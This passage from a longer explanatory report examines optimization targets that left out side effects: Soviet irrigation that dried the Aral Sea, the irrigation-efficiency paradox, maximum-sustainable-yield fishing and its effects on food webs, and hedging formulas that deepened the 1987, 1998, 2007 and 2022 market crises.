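Farmers flush the salt out with more water. This raises the water table further unless the land has good drains, which carry the salt downstream. Drainage water in the basin often contained more than three grams of salt per litre, and much of it flowed back into rivers from which other farmers irrigated. EBSCO's *Supreme Soviet Declares the Aral Sea a Disaster Area* describes how salt and demand for water kept increasing each other until farmers abandoned land. A Soviet text translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Fate of the Aral Sea* also lists decades of growing cotton without rotation as a cause, and acknowledges that irrigated cropland was shrinking even as farmers brought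 new land into use. Micklin estimates that the basin's irrigated area was still growing in 1987, so that loss may have been local or very recent. The accounts all describe land becoming less productive, but they don't measure how much cotton was lost to salt.

### Planners expected the sea to shrink

The idea of sacrificing the Aral Sea was older than the Soviet Union. Peterson's history *Pipe Dreams* traces it to the irrigation schemes of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Around 1908 the Russian geographer Voeikov argued that river water was useful only if it evaporated from plants, so people could let the sea shrink drastically. In 1939 the head of the Uzbek Communist Party complained that the Amu Darya "carries its waters to the Aral Sea without any use".

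When Soviet planners prepared the major expansion of irrigation in the 1950s and 1960s, they predicted that it would make the Aral Sea much smaller. Micklin found that a number of experts thought this worthwhile, because a cubic metre of water earned far more when used on a field than when left to reach the sea. Some thought it desirable for the sea to shrink to a small brine lake. In 1968 the official newspaper *Pravda* reported that the sea would essentially no longer exist by the end of the century. In the archives Wheeler found a 1971 resolution in which a scientific council stated that the benefit of irrigation "by far exceeds" the expected damage. The council listed losses to fishing, shipping and herding as future losses, although they had already begun, and left out rising salinity.

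As the sea dried, calcium and sodium salts settled together, and no hard crust formed to keep the wind from lifting them. The planners had assumed that the calcium salts, which do little harm to plants, would settle first and that the more toxic sodium salts would later form such a crust. Experts also denied that the sea affected the climate beyond its immediate shore. A few scientists warned of serious damage, but planners ignored them. The planners knowingly disregarded the sea, but most of them did not foresee the salt storms.

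Some officials wanted to save the Aral Sea. In 1965 the Soviet Council of Ministers resolved to protect the fishery and ordered a plan for sharing the basin's water, but the plan never appeared. Many also counted on a 2,500-kilometre canal from Siberia's rivers, which was to bring 27 cubic kilometres of water a year in its first stage. The canal was mainly for irrigation but would also have helped the sea. The government stopped work on it in 1986.

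Wheeler doubts that the comparison of cotton with fish was the real reason for the policy. He argues that, on a strict count of costs and benefits, repairing leaking canals would have made more sense than digging new ones with diminishing returns. But ministries and local leaders gained money and power from new construction, and water cost them nothing. This helps explain why they kept expanding irrigation after it was clear that it was damaging the fields as well as the sea.

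### Why drip irrigation can use more water

Governments elsewhere have tried to save water by paying farmers to irrigate more efficiently. Drip irrigation, for example, pipes small amounts of water directly to the roots. It can reduce a farm's withdrawals but still leave less water in the river basin.

Suppose a farm withdraws 100 units of water. Crops and evaporation consume 60, and the other 40 seep into the ground or run back to the river, where other people and wildlife can use them. With drip irrigation, the farm withdraws only 80 units, but crops and evaporation consume 75 of them and 5 return. The farm's water meter shows a saving of 20 units, while the basin loses 15 more than before.

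Consumption can rise because evenly watered crops grow better and transpire more, and because farmers use the water they save to plant more land or thirstier crops. Ward and Pulido-Velazquez (2008) modelled the upper Rio Grande basin in North America and found that subsidies for drip irrigation increased the total loss of water. *The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that higher efficiency rarely makes more water available to the public. Higher efficiency can raise both the water consumed per hectare and the amount that farmers pump from underground, according to Water Source's summary of their findings, *Research shows irrigation efficiency projects actually lead to more water use*.

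Something similar had already happened in the Aral basin, where a Soviet efficiency drive cut irrigation withdrawals from 120 to 104 cubic kilometres a year between 1980 and 1987, although the irrigated area grew by 17%. Micklin had no figure for consumption in 1987 but thought it had probably stayed near its 1980 level of 80 cubic kilometres. If so, the flow back from the fields fell from 40 to about 24 cubic kilometres a year, and no extra water reached the sea.

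Since 2021, Uzbekistan has tried again to use irrigation water more efficiently. An official of the intergovernmental fund for saving the Aral Sea told Wise that the country had cut its intake for irrigation by eight cubic kilometres, but that no additional water had yet reached the ecosystem. Uzbekistan's cotton harvest has grown by 50% since 2020, which has more than cancelled the gain in efficiency.

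More efficient irrigation on a farm saves water for the basin only if the farm's surplus water was previously lost to the basin. In the early 1980s, about 21 of the Aral basin's 34 cubic kilometres of drainage water returned to rivers each year. The other 13 evaporated in the desert or collected in hollows. Reducing that loss would have saved water, though it would also have harmed fish and birds in the new lakes the drainage had formed. Grafton and his co-authors therefore want governments to account for all the water in a basin and to cap what farmers take out. The cap matters because better pipes alone give farmers no reason to leave the saved water in the river.

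### The two parts of the sea in 2026

The Aral Sea split in two in the late 1980s. In 2005 Kazakhstan completed the 13-kilometre Kokaral Dam, which stops the Syr Darya's water from draining out of the small northern part into the southern one. The northern water level stabilised and fishing resumed. Some villages prospered, though Wheeler found that fishermen often exceeded their quotas and could not sell the extra fish openly, so it never reached the new factories in Aralsk.

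The North Aral Sea grew from 18.9 cubic kilometres in 2022 to 23.4 in August 2026, according to UZ24's *Shimoliy Orolga suv qaytmoqda* (2026). That is about 2% of what the whole Aral Sea held in 1960. The Syr Darya delivered about 1.2 cubic kilometres between October 2025 and August 2026, compared with 13 to 16 a year before 1960. Kazakhstan plans to rebuild the dam and raise the northern sea's volume to 34 cubic kilometres.

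The southern part has not recovered. The Amu Darya no longer reaches it, and the remaining water is too salty for fish, so local people harvest brine shrimp eggs. In Uzbekistan, the government and its partners have planted millions of salt-tolerant saxaul trees to hold down the dust. A map in Wise's article shows that the whole sea covered 1,960 square miles (about 5,100 square kilometres) in 2025, less than a tenth of its 1960 area.

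### The five questions

1. What was the target? More cotton, from more irrigated land.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Largely, although officials inflated the harvests.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? The sea and its fishery were untargeted, since planners had forecast their decline and gave it little weight. The salt storms were in effect unmodelled, because the planners' chemistry ruled them out. In the later efficiency programmes, water withdrawn was a poor proxy for water consumed.
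4. How did the harm come to light? Fishery officials were reporting shrinking catches by 1962, and satellites revealed the dust in 1975. The drying became a public scandal only in the late 1980s, when the Soviet press could discuss it freely.
5. How large was it? Micklin says that no accurate figures exist. A Soviet study of 1983 put the damage along the lower Amu Darya at 92.6 million rubles a year, and a popular article gave 1.5 to 2 billion for the whole region without explaining how it got there. A harm-to-gain ratio would also need the value of the additional cotton, after subtracting the cost of the canals and the harvests lost to salt.

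## Fishing for the maximum yield of one species, 1950s to today

Fishery managers worked from an explicit equation for how fish stocks grow, which makes their case the closest so far to an AI system with a world model. They used the equation to calculate their target, the *maximum sustainable yield* (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year.

*MSY needs no epitaph—but it was abused* (Pauly and Froese, 2020) traces the target of maximum sustainable yield (MSY) to W. M. Chapman, who published a bell-shaped curve of catch against fishing effort in a US State Department magazine in 1949, with no theory to explain its shape. The curve suited American interests because it placed the Latin American tuna that the US fleet wanted on the underfished side and the Alaskan salmon that Japan wanted on the overfished side. In 1954, M. B. Schaefer gave the target a theoretical basis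 in population growth. Most regional fishery bodies have since adopted it, according to Tsikliras and Froese (2019). The European Commission used it for six of the stocks in its November 2026 proposals (*EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

### The largest catch a stock can replace

Suppose a stock weighs *B* tonnes. Without fishing it would settle at *K* tonnes, the most that its surroundings can support, and *r* is its yearly growth rate when it is very small. In Schaefer's model, the stock grows each year by

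*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*).

A small stock adds little weight because few fish are breeding, and a stock near *K* adds little because food runs short. If boats catch exactly one year's growth, the stock stays the same size, so the largest sustainable catch is at the peak of the growth curve. The curve's slope, *r*(1 − 2*B*/*K*), is zero when *B* = *K*/2. At that size the yield is *rK*/4, and the fishing rate (catch divided by stock) is *r*/2.

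If *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 500 tonnes gives the largest sustainable catch, which is 100 tonnes a year at a fishing rate of 0.2. At any constant fishing rate *F* below *r*, the stock settles at *K*(1 − *F*/*r*).

| Fishing rate | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 750 | 75 |
| 0.14 | 650 | 91 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 |
| 0.30 | 250 | 75 |

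When fishing reduces the stock by 250 tonnes, it can yield a catch of 75 tonnes a year. Reducing the stock by another 250 tonnes adds only 25 tonnes to the annual catch. Taking the last part of the maximum yield therefore leaves much less food for anything that eats these fish.

The target is also risky for the stock. If a bad year reduces the stock to 450 tonnes, it grows by only 99 tonnes, so boats that keep taking 100 tonnes will shrink it further each year. Taking a fixed 20% of the stock is safer because the catch drops to 90 tonnes and the stock recovers.

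Within the model, 100 tonnes is provably the maximum yield. The model accounts for what penguins eat only through the constants *r* and *K*, and it has no variable for the number of penguins.

### What the equation leaves out

Predators lose food even when managers meet the target exactly, because meeting it halves the stock of their prey. In practice, managers traditionally aimed to reduce stocks to 30 to 50% of their unfished weight, according to *Dynamic Changes in Marine Ecosystems* (2006), a report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body.

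The equation also leaves out the prey of the fish that people catch. BCcampus' *Tutorial: Maximum sustainable yield* (2023) teaches this with a computer model of an invented bay. When boats there catch more cod, whiting multiply and eat more anchovy. Mackerel, which also eat anchovy, then decline, even though fishing for them has not increased.

Nets also take bycatch, the animals a crew didn't set out to catch. Suppose a slow-growing species with *r* = 0.15 swims among the fish in the example, and the nets take 20% of it each year too. Its population grows by at most 15% a year, so it dies out while the boats still land their 100 tonnes. The National Research Council describes the same problem among Pacific salmon, where productive and unproductive populations mix at sea and fishing is likely to deplete or wipe out the less productive ones.

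Damage to seabed habitat depends on the gear and how long boats fish, so two fleets can land the same tonnage but do very different amounts of harm.

**Age structure** is missing from *B*, which measures only weight. Among Pacific rockfish, older females produce larvae that are far more likely to survive, so 500 tonnes of young fish contribute less to the next generation than the same weight of mixed ages. Fisheries that take the largest fish also tend to remove the fastest growers, which over generations can favour slow growth.

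Critics knew about much of this early. Larkin (1977), in *An Epitaph for the Concept of Maximum Sustained Yield*, argued that MSY put stocks at too much risk and ignored every species except the one being fished. Pauly and Froese call the epitaph premature and blame much of the damage on misuse of MSY. They say managers should treat MSY as a limit to stay clear of, because aiming exactly at it leaves the stock too small half the time. They want stocks of prey fish kept above 60% of their unfished biomass.

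### Plain overfishing is a different failure

Many well-known fishery collapses don't belong in this record because the fleets missed their target, the maximum sustainable yield. In the late 1960s, boats off Namibia caught sardines much faster than the stock could replace them. The stock collapsed, and jellyfish became abundant there. The sardines had still not recovered half a century later, and Namibia closed the fishery in 2018. This case shows how much an ecosystem can change when a prey fish disappears, but it isn't evidence against fishing at that yield.

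Managers calculated one combined yield for separate populations of orange roughy, a deep-sea fish, on different underwater mountains, even though fish on one mountain do not replace those on another. Pauly and Froese report that many of the spawning groups collapsed.

The National Research Council notes that many fisheries have repeatedly exceeded the fishing rate for maximum sustainable yield. It is hard to find places where boats kept to that rate for decades and researchers measured everything else, so much of the evidence on its effects comes from simulations.

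### Simulations of whole food webs

In *Possible ecosystem impacts of applying MSY policies from single-species assessment* (2005), Walters, Christensen and colleagues used Ecosim, a program that tracks the weight of each group of animals in a food web and how much each group eats of the others. They fitted it to long-term data from real ecosystems. In 11 of these model ecosystems, they simulated fishing every species at the rate that would maximise its own yield if nothing else changed. In general, the food webs deteriorated severely and top predators disappeared. Catches also differed greatly from the single-species predictions, some higher and some lower.

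The invented bay shows how such errors arise. If the program holds all other species constant, the best yearly shrimp catch is 2.46 units. When the other species can respond, the best catch is only 0.62, because the animals that eat shrimp compete with the boats. For anchovy, holding the other species constant gives a figure that is too low, 1.56 instead of at least 3.15.

The test by Walters and colleagues was harsher than most real policies. As the National Research Council points out, it included prey fish that people had hardly fished before, so predators that lost one food could not switch to another. Fishing at 70% of the single-species rate did better overall. In the example above, this lower rate is 0.14 and reduces the catch by 9 tonnes out of 100.

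Smith, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Impacts of Fishing Low–Trophic Level Species on Marine Ecosystems*, studied only species near the bottom of the food web, such as anchovy, sardine and krill. These species supply over 30% of the world's catch, and most of that share becomes feed for livestock and farmed fish. The study used three types of ecosystem model and covered the North Sea and the seas off Peru, South Africa, California and southeast Australia. For each sea, the researchers simulated depleting up to five such species, one at a time, at levels ranging from no fishing to complete removal. They counted how many other groups of animals changed in total weight by more than 40%.

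The damage varied widely. Removing a quarter of a prey stock changed some groups by more than 60%, but most effects on seabirds and marine mammals were small. The effects of fishing a given species also depended on the region. Off Peru, fishing anchovy had large effects and fishing sardine had small ones, while off South Africa sardine mattered more. Fishing a species always had large effects when it made up a large share of the animals in its ecosystem. Peruvian anchovy, for example, account for up to 35% of the weight of all consumers in their waters.

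In these models, the maximum yield came when fishing had removed close to 60% of a prey stock. If fishing removed only 25%, the effects on other species were much smaller and the long-term catch fell by slightly less than 20%. In most cases, fishing at less than half the MSY rate would keep the reduction in the stock to 25%. The simple equation gives a similar loss of catch, since a stock at 75% of its unfished size yields 75% of the maximum. Smith and colleagues found the broad trade-off in all three model types, but they warn against using their models to set particular quotas because the choice of model affects which species suffer.

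### Do predators decline when their prey does?

The main challenge to these simulations is *When does fishing forage species affect their predators?* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2017). Walters, who led the 2005 simulations, co-wrote it. Forage species are small prey fish and squid. The researchers collected data on 11 forage species in the United States and found 50 predator-prey pairs in which the prey made up at least a fifth of the predator's diet and both had population records. For each pair, they tested whether the predator's population grew faster when the prey was more abundant.

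Half of the pairs showed a positive relationship, but only four were statistically significant, and in those the prey explained between 10 and 34% of the variation. With 50 such tests, chance alone would produce one or two. Six of the predators, all of them fish or sharks, had clearly declined over the years.

Hilborn and colleagues give several reasons why the link may be weak. Prey fish numbers fluctuate even without fishing, in some cases a thousandfold, and predators have to cope with that anyway. Many predators can switch to other food. Some also eat fish younger than those the boats catch. Striped bass in Massachusetts eat menhaden that average 8.4 centimetres, whereas the fishery takes them at 28. If the number of young fish depends mainly on ocean conditions, fishing the adults does not reduce these predators' food. For five of seven species, statistical tests favoured ocean conditions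 over the number of spawning adults as the explanation for how many young fish there were.

These are serious objections to models that treat every tonne of prey as equally available to every predator. The 50 comparisons are weaker evidence. In nearly half of them, the margin of error included a strong positive effect. They tested one prey at a time, so they could miss a predator that suffers only when several prey decline together. They also covered only American fisheries, which Hilborn and colleagues say are among the best managed in the world. Twenty-seven fishing groups and companies funded three of the seven authors. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, partly funded the study by Smith and colleagues.

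Critics replied in *The strong connection between forage fish and their predators* (Pikitch, Boersma and colleagues, 2018). Hilborn and colleagues had supported their case by citing criticism of reused food-web models by Essington and Plagányi, who were both among the 13 people who signed the reply. Evidently the two thought that the models had faults but that the connection was real. Free and colleagues (2021) set out both positions and note that field studies have found reduced breeding success in seabirds due to fishing for prey fish. Hilborn and colleagues accept that breeding depends on how much prey is near the nest, but they doubt that this shows up in a predator's total numbers, or that one rule for all prey fish makes sense.

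Evidence also suggests that single-species management can achieve its own goals. The National Research Council says that central controls have reduced or prevented overfishing in many fisheries, though they failed in others. In the Baltic, EU ministers raised the sprat limit for 2027 by 44% because the stock had grown, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). Cod, which eat sprat, have not recovered from their collapse there. The growth in sprat may be partly due to the scarcity of cod, so it is a poor measure of the health of the whole sea.

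### Birds that feed near their nests

Breeding seabirds are the most plausible victims of a fishery that meets its target, because they can't follow their prey far. African penguins eat sardine and anchovy. Hilborn and colleagues cite a study of the Robben Island colony which found that penguins declined mainly because sardines moved elsewhere, not because the total number of sardines fell. Managers who set a quota based on the whole stock would not detect that problem, and the quota would not prevent boats from gathering near a colony.

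In March 2025, conservation groups that had sued the South African government won an agreement that keeps sardine and anchovy boats out of waters around six penguin colonies. Eighteen months later the penguins were losing weight, according to *The penguins won in court but they are still losing at sea* (Cruise, 2026). But by then sardines were dying along 2,600 kilometres of coast, and *Sardine fishery faces possible restrictions as PHV mortality spreads* (Bega, 2026) links the deaths to a herpesvirus. *South Africa: Mass Sardine Die-Off* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that researchers had recorded weight loss at three of seven colonies by August, and that similar die-offs in Australia starved little penguins and reduced their breeding for several years.

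The government limited each company to 25% of its remaining sardine quota until 2 October. GroundUp reports in *South Africa: Stop Sardine Fishing, Warn Conservationists* (2026) that conservationists wanted fishing to stop until scientists knew how many sardines were left, while the industry said halting all fishing for small open-sea species would cost over 400 million rand. Coetzee (2026) countered in *Response to sardine mortality must be grounded in science and evidence* that the evidence did not establish that the die-off had caused widespread starvation, or that a full closure was the only defensible response. Because a virus was killing their prey, the penguins' condition in 2026 can't show how fishing affects them or whether the closures work.

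The case against fishing is stronger for sandeels, small burrowing fish that North Sea boats catch for fishmeal and oil. They had the largest effects of any species that Smith and colleagues tested in their North Sea models. Off eastern Scotland, kittiwakes (small gulls) bred poorly while a sandeel fishery operated near their colonies in the 1990s, and the authorities closed the area in 2000. In 2024 Britain closed all Scottish waters and the English part of the North Sea to sandeel fishing. The European Union challenged the closures in arbitration, where the British exhibits included *Ecopath with Ecosim* (Christensen and Walters, 2004), a guide to the software behind the food-web simulations. In 2025 the tribunal accepted the scientific basis for the closures and upheld the Scottish one. It found that Britain had not properly weighed the cost to EU boats when it closed English waters, but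 did not order it to reopen them.

Other managers have kept the fishery open and set catch limits that reserve food for predators, as with Atlantic menhaden.

### The five questions

1. What was the target? The largest catch of one species that its stock could replace every year.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? In some fisheries, though many others overshot it.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? Predators, prey, bycatch and habitat were unmodelled, since the equation has one stock and no other species. Where managers later knew about hungry seabirds and kept the same quota, the birds became untargeted. The weight of a stock was a poor proxy for its ability to breed, and also for the food within a bird's reach.
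4. How did the harm come to light? Biologists counted chicks at seabird colonies, and others built food-web models that included the missing species.
5. How large was it? Large in some simulations and small in most of the American population records. A harm-to-gain ratio would need a value for the lost predators and a count of how many fishing removed, and for most fisheries nobody has either.

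## Hedging and risk models that deepened market crashes, since the 1980s

In the 1980s, investors adopted formulas to limit their losses by hedging, which means holding a position that offsets a loss elsewhere. The formulas left out the behavior of other investors. Many of these hedges worked well in ordinary markets, but when enough firms followed similar rules, they all had to sell at the same time, which pushed down the prices they received.

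### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance is a rule for moving a fund's money between shares and cash to keep the fund's value above a chosen floor. The amount by which the fund exceeds its floor is called the *cushion*, and in a simple version of the rule, the fund keeps a fixed multiple of the cushion in shares. A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiple of four has a cushion of 20, so it holds 80 in shares and 20 in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the shares are worth 72 and the fund 92. The cushion is then 12, so the fund can hold only 48 in shares and must sell 24.

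The theory came from option pricing. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it pays out when the share falls. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) sets out how a trader can copy a put without buying one. Let *Π* be the option's price, *p* the share's price, and *Δ* = d*Π*/d*p* the rate at which the option's price changes with the share's, which is negative for a put. The trader borrows and sells |*Δ*| shares and holds *Π* − *pΔ* in cash. If the share price moves to *p′*, the portfolio is worth *Π* + *Δ*(*p′* − *p*), which is close to the option's new price. As the share falls, *Δ* moves towards −1, so the trader has to sell more shares.

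The copy is accurate only for small price moves, and only if the trader can trade at *p′*. The derivation also treats *p′* as given, which is reasonable for one small fund because its sales barely affect the price. The assumption fails when much of the market is selling by the same formula, and the formula has no variable for how many others are using it.

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Commission, reported that by October 1987 managers were running between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. It found that a typical program required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after the market fell 10%, much like the 24 out of 100 above. Pension funds had also bought more shares than they otherwise would have, because they expected the insurance to get them out in time.

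### The crash of 19 October 1987

On Wednesday 14 October 1987, the US government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected, and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax breaks for corporate takeovers. Shares fell about 10% in three days. By then, portfolio insurers' formulas required them to sell at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

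Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market, because these were cheaper and quicker to trade than shares. Their selling lowered futures prices, so traders called index arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling to the stock exchange. The table shows the sales that the Commission traced to portfolio insurers.

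| Date (October 1987) | Dow Jones index (points) | Insurers' futures sales | Share of futures volume, without floor traders | Insurers' share sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 | −95 | $0.5 billion | 14% | not given |
| Thursday 15 | −57 | $1.0 billion | 19% | $0.3 billion |
| Friday 16 | −108 | $2.1 billion | 26% | $0.6 billion |
| Monday 19 | −508 | $4.0 billion | 43% | $1.7 billion |
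| Tuesday 20 | +102 | $2.8 billion | 38% | $0.7 billion |

The market fell 22.6% on Monday, its largest one-day fall ever. A single institution sent 13 waves of sell orders to the exchange, each worth almost $100 million. The Commission estimated that the formulas required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over these few days, about the value of all the shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange on Monday, a record day for trading.

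### How much of the fall did the insurers cause?

Mark Rubinstein and his business partner, the Berkeley economist Hayne Leland, sold portfolio insurance, an idea Leland had first published in 1980. In his defence of it, *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash* (1988), Rubinstein estimated that insurers accounted for perhaps 12% of the dollar change in net sold positions on 19 October 1987. He thought it unlikely that this share mattered much compared with the trade and budget deficits, the falling dollar and doubts about the market system.

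The insurers' share of Monday's trading depends on what is counted. They sold nearly $6 billion, about 14% of the $41 billion of shares and futures that traded, but they accounted for 43% of futures volume excluding floor traders, who buy and resell all day. Neither percentage measures the effect on prices. Only 3% of American shares changed hands during the crash, and those trades reset the price of the other 97%. The insurers also sold regardless of price, and hedge funds and other traders could see that the insurers had fallen behind on their selling. Some of these traders sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had caught up, so the insurers' own sales understate their influence.

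Leland's later work also weakens the defence. In 1990 he and Gerard Gennotte showed that insured assets worth 5% of the market could set off a 30% fall if nobody else knew the insurers planned to sell, as *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports. Other investors would take the sales as a sign of bad news. However, the insured funds of 1987 made up only 2 or 3% of the market, and professional traders knew about them.

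Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, raised the better objection that some of the insured funds would have sold anyway. Investors had cut their losses by selling into falling markets long before anyone had a formula for it. In his survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors had some policy of this kind, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. Shiller put more weight on a widespread expectation of a crash, since about half of the institutions and a third of the individuals recalled thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before. However, people who had just lived through a crash may have remembered more foreboding than they felt. Shiller also allowed that marketing may have turned portfolio insurance into a fad that created new sellers, which would fit its fourfold growth in 1987.

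The futures exchange in Chicago stopped trading at 12:15 p.m. on Tuesday, which cut most insurers off from the market, and the Dow gained 125 points in 45 minutes. The exchange reopened soon after one o'clock, the insurers resumed selling, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This suggests that the insurers' selling pushed prices down, but it may not account for the whole swing, because the halt also hid the alarmingly low futures price from other investors and companies were announcing share buybacks that day. London had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened, which is some evidence against blaming the insurers, but it was partly catching up after a hurricane closed its market on Friday.

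Portfolio insurance very probably made the 1987 crash faster and deeper, though nobody has established by how much. The speed of selling may matter as much as the amount sold. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) used a model to predict price falls from the amounts sold in several crashes, and found that prices in 1929 fell less than predicted. They suggest that slower selling steadied the market.

The insured funds suffered too. If the fund in the example had made only a third of its required sales by Friday, as insurers in general had, it would have started Monday with 64 in shares and 28 in cash. If it could not trade that day, a 22.6% fall in share prices would have left it with 77.5, below its floor of 80. A fund that had made all its sales would have ended at about 81. According to Rubinstein, most real programs kept to their floors, but many did worse than their clients expected, and cautious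 programs that were already about half hedged probably did better than aggressive ones.

### Value at risk

Banks adopted a different kind of formula, *value at risk*, which estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example on one day in a hundred. Suppose a bank holds £1 billion of bonds whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 1%. If the changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred, so the value at risk is £23.3 million. If that is the bank's limit and the standard deviation doubles, the bank has to sell half the bonds to return to the limit.

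This is prudent for one bank, but if ten banks use the same model and limit, they put £5 billion of bonds on sale at the same time. The price drops, measured volatility rises again, and the banks must sell again to stay within the limit. Danielsson and Shin call this *endogenous risk*, meaning risk that arises or grows within the system. It occurs only when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. They compare the usual models to roulette, where no bet affects the wheel, and markets in a crisis to poker.

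Their main illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so badly on its opening day in 2000 that it had to close for over 18 months. Its engineers had presumably assumed that the small sideways push of each walker's step would cancel out across a crowd. But when the bridge moved, everyone shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which moved it further. In later tests, the bridge hardly swayed with up to 156 people on it, but ten more made the movement grow sharply, so a test with fewer people would not have revealed the problem.

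Danielsson and Shin apply the idea to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund that failed in 1998. LTCM bought bonds that were hard to sell and paid slightly more, and bet against similar bonds that were easy to sell. A general change in interest rates would affect both sides about equally, so the position looked safe enough to finance with heavy borrowing. LTCM's success attracted imitators, who narrowed the profit on each trade and borrowed more to make up for it. In July 1998 the investment bank Salomon Brothers closed its own bond arbitrage desk. As firms unwound these trades, prices moved against everyone who still held them, lenders demanded more collateral, and more firms had to sell. The hedge protected LTCM against changes in interest rates, but not against losses caused by other firms leaving the same trades.

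This account explains why supposedly unrelated trades lost money together, but Danielsson and Shin do not measure how much of the losses came from forced selling. They give more specific evidence about the dollar, which many funds had bought with borrowed yen. In one week of October 1998, the dollar fell about 15% against the yen but less than 2% against the German mark. The difference points to funds abandoning that trade rather than a general loss of faith in the dollar.

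Something similar happened in August 2007 to "quants", funds that choose shares with statistical models. Many of them bought some shares and bet against others so that market-wide movements would roughly cancel out. In the week of 6 August, prominent quant funds lost between 5% and more than 30%, according to the finance magazine CFO. Khandani and Lo studied hedge-fund data and a simulated version of the strategy in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). They proposed that one large fund or trading desk had to sell quickly, possibly to meet a demand for collateral or to reduce its risk, and that this hurt every fund with similar holdings. They did not identify the seller, so the explanation remained a hypothesis. A 2008 sequel, subtitled *Evidence from Factors and Transactions Data*, found signs that funds had begun unwinding these positions in July.

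### British pension funds in 2022

Many British companies have promised their former workers a set pension. The cost of such a promise depends on interest rates. At 2% inflation and 3% interest, a scheme needs about £68 today to pay a pension worth £100 in today's money in 40 years. If interest rates fall to 2%, it needs £100, and if they rise to 4%, only £46. Schemes hedge this risk with British government bonds, called gilts, whose prices also rise when interest rates fall. But many schemes had too little money to cover their promises, and wanted to keep some of what they had in shares to earn more. So they invested in *liability-driven investment* (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts than the scheme could afford with its own money.

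*What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024), on the Bank of England's staff blog, gives an example with high borrowing. A pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilts fall 20%, the fund's assets are worth £120, the same as its debt, and its capital is gone. A rise in interest rates of only about one percentage point would cause that fall in a 20-year gilt. The scheme still has £70 elsewhere and its pension promises have become cheaper, but the lenders have a claim only on the fund.

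On 23 September 2022, the British government announced an expansionary mini-budget. Interest rates on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 percentage points in a few days. In the speech *Risks from leverage*, Breeden (2022), a Bank of England official, described what followed. The LDI funds used up their cash reserves as lenders demanded more collateral, and then had to ask the pension schemes for money or sell gilts. The worst trouble was in pooled funds, each of which served many small schemes. These schemes usually had a week or two to pay in, which was far too slow, and some could choose not to pay. Selling gilts pushed their price down further, which led to new demands for collateral. On 28 September the Bank stepped in to stop the spiral, buying £19.3 billion of gilts over 13 days.

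Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *Fire sales of safe assets*, estimated that selling by LDI funds caused at least half of the total fall in long-dated gilts. The funds sold about £25 billion of gilts in the five weeks after the mini-budget. To separate the effect of these sales from that of the mini-budget, which would have lowered gilt prices anyway, they compared gilts of similar maturity in the same hour of the same day, some heavily held by LDI funds and some not. The two groups had moved together before 23 September. Afterwards the heavily held gilts fell further. The gap reached 6.9% at its widest, on the most cautious estimate, and closed by the end of October.

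The 6.9% is a strong result because news about the economy should affect two similar gilts alike. The estimate of "half" derived from it is rougher. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the mini-budget from that of anything else that affected all gilts that week, so it does not show that the government caused the other half.

Breeden blamed poorly managed borrowing. Pinter and colleagues reply that the LDI funds' debt was no more than 15 to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and the pension schemes, and they put more blame on the barrier between the funds and the schemes. Life insurers with similar investments kept their debts on their own balance sheets and had much less trouble. The two explanations are compatible, since a fund with no debt would not have needed to find collateral, and one with quick access to its owners' money would not have needed to sell assets. Regulators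 have since required larger liquidity buffers.

As in 1987, a few firms did most of the selling. Central Banking's *BoE paper explores ‘anatomy’ of gilts crisis* reports that three firms accounted for 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales. Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* finds that firms with more borrowing and derivatives before the crisis sold more. Other investors again made things worse. Hedge funds had profited from the falling price and could have bought gilts, but trading records suggest that some waited for the price to fall further.

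### The five questions

1. What was the target? For insured funds, a value above the floor. For banks, a value at risk below the limit. For pension schemes, assets that rose and fell with the cost of their pensions.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Usually, until a crash. Most insured funds kept to their floors even in 1987, but LTCM's hedges failed. In 2022 the pension schemes became more solvent, while some of the LDI funds that held their hedges were heading for a value of zero, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools*.
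3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? The effect of everyone's selling on the price was unmodelled in the insurance formulas and the usual value-at-risk models. Volatility in calm markets was a poor proxy for risk in a crisis. By 2022 the danger was known, as the Bank had run a stress simulation of LDI funds in 2018, but a pension scheme's target gave no weight to other people who needed a working gilt market.
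4. How did the harm come to light? Prices collapsed within hours or days. Investigators then used trading records to work out who had sold.
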